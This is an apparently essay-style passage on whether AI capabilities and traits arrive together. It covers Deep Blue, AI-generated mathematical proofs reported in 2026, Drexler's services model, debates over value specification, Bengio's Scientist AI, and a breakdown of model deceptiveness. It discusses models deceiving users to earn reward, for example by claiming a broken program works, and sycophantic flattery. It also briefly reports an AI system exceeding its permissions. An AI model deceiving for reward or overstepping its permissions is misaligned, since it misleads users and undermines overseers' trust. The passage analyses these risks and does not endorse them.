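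*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Ernest Davis, points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer even simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, that a reasoner who can step back from a task is far more adaptable than one who can't. He was writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Deep Blue's later victory showed that a program could win without this ability, but it didn't undermine the broader claim about adaptability.

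In 1996 Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't, just as one can fly without flapping wings. In a 2013 profile quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said he still didn't think we had learned anything about human chess from Deep Blue. Language models troubled him much more, and in a 2023 interview he said they had shaken some of his deepest beliefs about the mind.

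Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person can consider only a few and so has to rely on judgement, which is also useful outside chess. Hofstadter's assumption may therefore have been true of people but false of machines that search so quickly. To infer that a machine with one trait will have another, we need a reason to think that no machine can have the first without the second.

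### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She also suggested that it might compose elaborate music, so she allowed that it might produce something new. She seems to have meant that any originality would come from the people who programmed it.

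Open mathematical problems are a good test of this because nobody knows the answers in advance. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, gave an AI system 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* still described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest mathematical successes.

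Much bigger claims followed within weeks. The table shows how far people outside the teams had checked the main ones by late November 2026. The first four concern Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

| Result | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Two independent groups confirmed the Lean proof |
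| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a Millennium problem about particle physics (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the Lean proof |
| One case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the flow of fluids (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof exists, but doesn't match the written paper |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | Claimed; part of the evidence was unpublished |
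| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Claimed; OpenAI published the output for experts to study |
| 372 groups of results in many fields (OpenAI) | 6 October | About 42% have Lean proofs; errors found in others |

Lean confirms that code proves the statement at the top of the file, but the proof can still mislead if that statement is not the real problem. Someone has to check this, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, and it says no outsider had yet reported doing so for the Riemann proof. However, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which two groups of Lean specialists express "full confidence" that the proof is correct. In the Navier–Stokes case, a team led by Anders Hansen found that OpenAI's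 code and paper contain different arguments, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The October collection is more mixed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed some success on roughly 9%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the cause was a sign error in one paper that also affected two others, and the company revised 14 more.

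The Riemann proof refutes Lovelace on the most natural reading. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he can't yet fully explain, so he could hardly have known how to order it to take them. If originating something means choosing the question, the evidence is weaker, since Alpöge chose this one. Some of OpenAI's October problems are so specific that some mathematicians suspect its model came up with them itself. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this from *Scientific American*, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

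These proofs also seem to involve different kinds of creativity. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many familiar ideas that people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. That sounds like Boden's combinational creativity. The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof used something "completely different", but mathematicians will need time to decide whether it changes the rules of their subject.

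It can also be hard to tell whose ideas a proof contains. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas in its Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI denied this.

Keating's mention of courage suggests one way creativity in machines may differ from creativity in people. Minsky (1982) argued in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that a genius has no special gift, only an unusual combination of ordinary abilities and traits, including common sense, skill, intense concern with a subject and enough confidence to withstand scorn. The recent proofs fit his view that creativity has ordinary parts, but they suggest that a machine doesn't need all of them. A mathematician needs courage to spend ten years on the Riemann hypothesis because she may wreck her career, but OpenAI's model had no career to risk when it spent about 88 hours on Navier–Stokes.

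Mathematics may suit machines unusually well, however. A system can try thousands of arguments and keep only those that the proof checker Lean accepts. Passing that check goes much of the way towards meeting the standard definition of creativity's requirement that the work be valuable. No program can certify a novel in this way, so these successes are weaker evidence about whether AI will write great novels.

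### Services without an agent

Other forecasters expected AI to have some of these traits without others. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that we picture a superintelligence as a single agent with its own aims because the intelligent beings we know are like that. He thought AI could instead develop as a large collection of services, such as translating documents or designing circuits, each with a limited task and budget. One service could be creating new services, so AI might help to improve AI, and surpass people at almost everything, without any system having long-term goals. Drexler accepted that people could also build general agents, but thought most of the benefits could be had without such agents.

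Drexler's picture has been a rather poor forecast of what companies would build. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, observe that the leading companies are trying to make generalist agents that plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. The writer Gwern Branwen predicted something like this in 2016, arguing that systems that act would win out over systems that only give advice, because acting makes them more useful and helps them learn. A single language model also now does many jobs that Drexler would have given to separate systems.

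But Drexler mainly argued that broad ability doesn't require a unified agent. The popularity of agents doesn't refute that, since companies build what customers will pay for. Even today's agents usually work on tasks that someone else has set, and we have no good evidence that one goal unites everything a model does for its millions of users. A limited task can still be unsafe, though, as when GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly exceeded its permissions while trying to finish the work people had given it.

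### Understanding values and caring about them

People disagree about whether early writers on AI risk expected machines to misunderstand what people value, or to understand it and not care. The dispute often begins with a parable in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has a device that can bring about any outcome he specifies, but it doesn't understand English, so he asks it to increase his mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

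Language models can usually understand what people mean. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should have changed the views of Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Barnett says they expected it to be difficult both to specify human values in a form that a machine could use and to make the machine care about them. He argues that the first problem was easier than MIRI had thought, because GPT-4 could tell people which outcomes were good about as reliably as an ordinary person could. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

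In a note added to his parable in 2024, Yudkowsky said he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people value. The parable was about how much information we would have to get into a machine's preferences, regardless of what it knew. Other MIRI writing supports him. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, in a passage Barnett quotes, points out that people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable don't start objecting to contraception. In the same way, a machine could work out what its designers intended without wanting to do it.

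Barnett's claim about the order in which abilities would arrive is better supported. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to handle language as well as GPT-4 does before matching people at science in general. They had assumed that machines would come to understand language and become dangerously capable at about the same time, and they were wrong. Developers can therefore use a model's understanding of values while the model is still too weak to do much harm.

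A model that judges most plans correctly may still not be good enough to use as a machine's goal. Suppose a planner considers a million plans, of which only one is excellent, and the model wrongly rates one in every thousand of the others as excellent. It will then rate about 1,000 bad plans as highly as the good one. A planner that picks at random from the top-rated plans has about one chance in 1,000 of choosing the good one, even though the model is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who asks the model about a few sensible plans will rarely notice the problem.

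When Barnett restated his view a year later, he put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what users mean and don't pursue the literal wording of an instruction to a disastrous extreme. This is evidence against the expectation that ordinary assistants would act like the device in the parable. It doesn't show whether the models care about what users want for its own sake, or what they would do if they were powerful enough to ignore us.

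### A bet on understanding without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a design, *Scientist AI*, that deliberately separates understanding from goals. One part would generate theories to explain what we observe, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Developers would train the system to explain what people do and say, not to imitate or please them. If a swindler says that his mine is full of copper, a system trained to imitate him learns to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead look for the best explanation of why he said it, which might be that he wants to sell shares.

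Such a system could help scientists, or estimate how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm so that people could block it. Bengio and colleagues worry that it might learn to influence the events it predicts. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. To prevent this, they would ask the system to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect. They also want a training objective with only one best solution, so that more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution and make hidden aims less likely.

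Yet it may be easy to turn a system like Scientist AI into an agent, as in Armstrong's example of a predicting computer that advises an obedient agent. Anyone with access could write a short program that repeatedly asks the system which step would be most likely to make money, then takes that step. The system might still have no goals, but the combination would behave as if it did. Bengio and colleagues could limit who uses the system and how, but this would restrict its users without changing the design.

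Another objection is that good science seems to involve pursuing aims. A researcher has to decide which problem is worth her time and when to abandon an idea. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can use its probabilities alone to work out which experiment would be most informative, and that it can model agents without being one. Their reply is plausible for choosing among a few experiments, but harder to assess for work like proving the Riemann hypothesis, which requires a long search through a vast number of possible steps. The design is still a research plan, so it is evidence only that some leading researchers think understanding and goals are causally separable.

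### Forecasting deceptiveness part by part

Most of these forecasts treated a trait as a unit. We could instead divide it into parts and ask how a developer's methods would affect each one. In the case of deceptiveness, planned deception has at least four parts, and the table covers the same three questions for each. The answers are based on reasoning, not research findings.

| Part | Do training tasks require it? | Does human text supply it? | Do developers select against it? |
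|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling what others believe | Often | Yes | No |
| Keeping a false account consistent | Not directly | Yes | Rarely |
| Having a goal that a false belief would serve | Sometimes | Yes | Only some goals |
| Being disposed to deceive for that goal | No, but flawed tests may reward it | Yes, along with honesty | Yes, when they notice it |

The first part, working out what others know and believe, will probably improve as models become more capable. A tutor has to work out why a pupil thinks that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, and a model can't predict the next line of most novels without keeping track of what each character knows. No developer would want to remove this ability, because a model without it would be a poor assistant.

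Few developers train models to maintain a lie, but a model that writes a long program or report has to remember what it has said and avoid contradicting it. The same skill helps a liar, who must also remember what is true. Crime novels and court reports contain plenty of examples of liars doing this. Developers could train a model to contradict itself whenever it lies, but it would be hard to do this without making its honest work worse.

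As developers give models longer tasks, models are likely to have more goals that they could advance by causing someone to believe something false. Suppose a company rewards a model when a customer believes that it has repaired a program. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program or by persuading the customer that a broken program works. It could do the second without hating the customer or wanting power. Developers can reduce the incentive to deceive by checking the program itself, but for many kinds of work, such as career advice, nobody can check the result for years.

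The disposition to deceive is the hardest part to predict. Developers penalize the lies they catch, which may teach a model to be honest or only to avoid the kinds of lie they catch. The result probably depends on how good the checks are, so we should expect models from different companies, and successive models from the same company, to differ more in this disposition than in their understanding of what others believe. Nothing in the first three parts would make the disposition disappear as models become more intelligent.

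Because these parts combine, a model can become less inclined to lie and still tell as many lies. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day, someone else's false belief would help it in 2% of them, and it lies in 1% of those cases. It tells 200 lies a day. If its developer halves its tendency to lie but gives it tasks in which such false beliefs are useful twice as often, it will still tell 200.

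The division leaves out deception that needs no plan. A chatbot can learn to flatter users because they rate flattery highly, without modelling anyone's beliefs, just as an orchid can fool a bee. This kind of deception depends mainly on what training rewards, and could appear in a very simple system.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This fits the forecast, but it can't count as a successful prediction because the finding came before the forecast. A better test would train models of several sizes in the same way, without rewarding honesty or penalizing lies. If the larger ones consistently lied less when they could gain by lying, the forecast would be wrong about the disposition to deceive, and those who expect intelligence to bring honesty would have some support.
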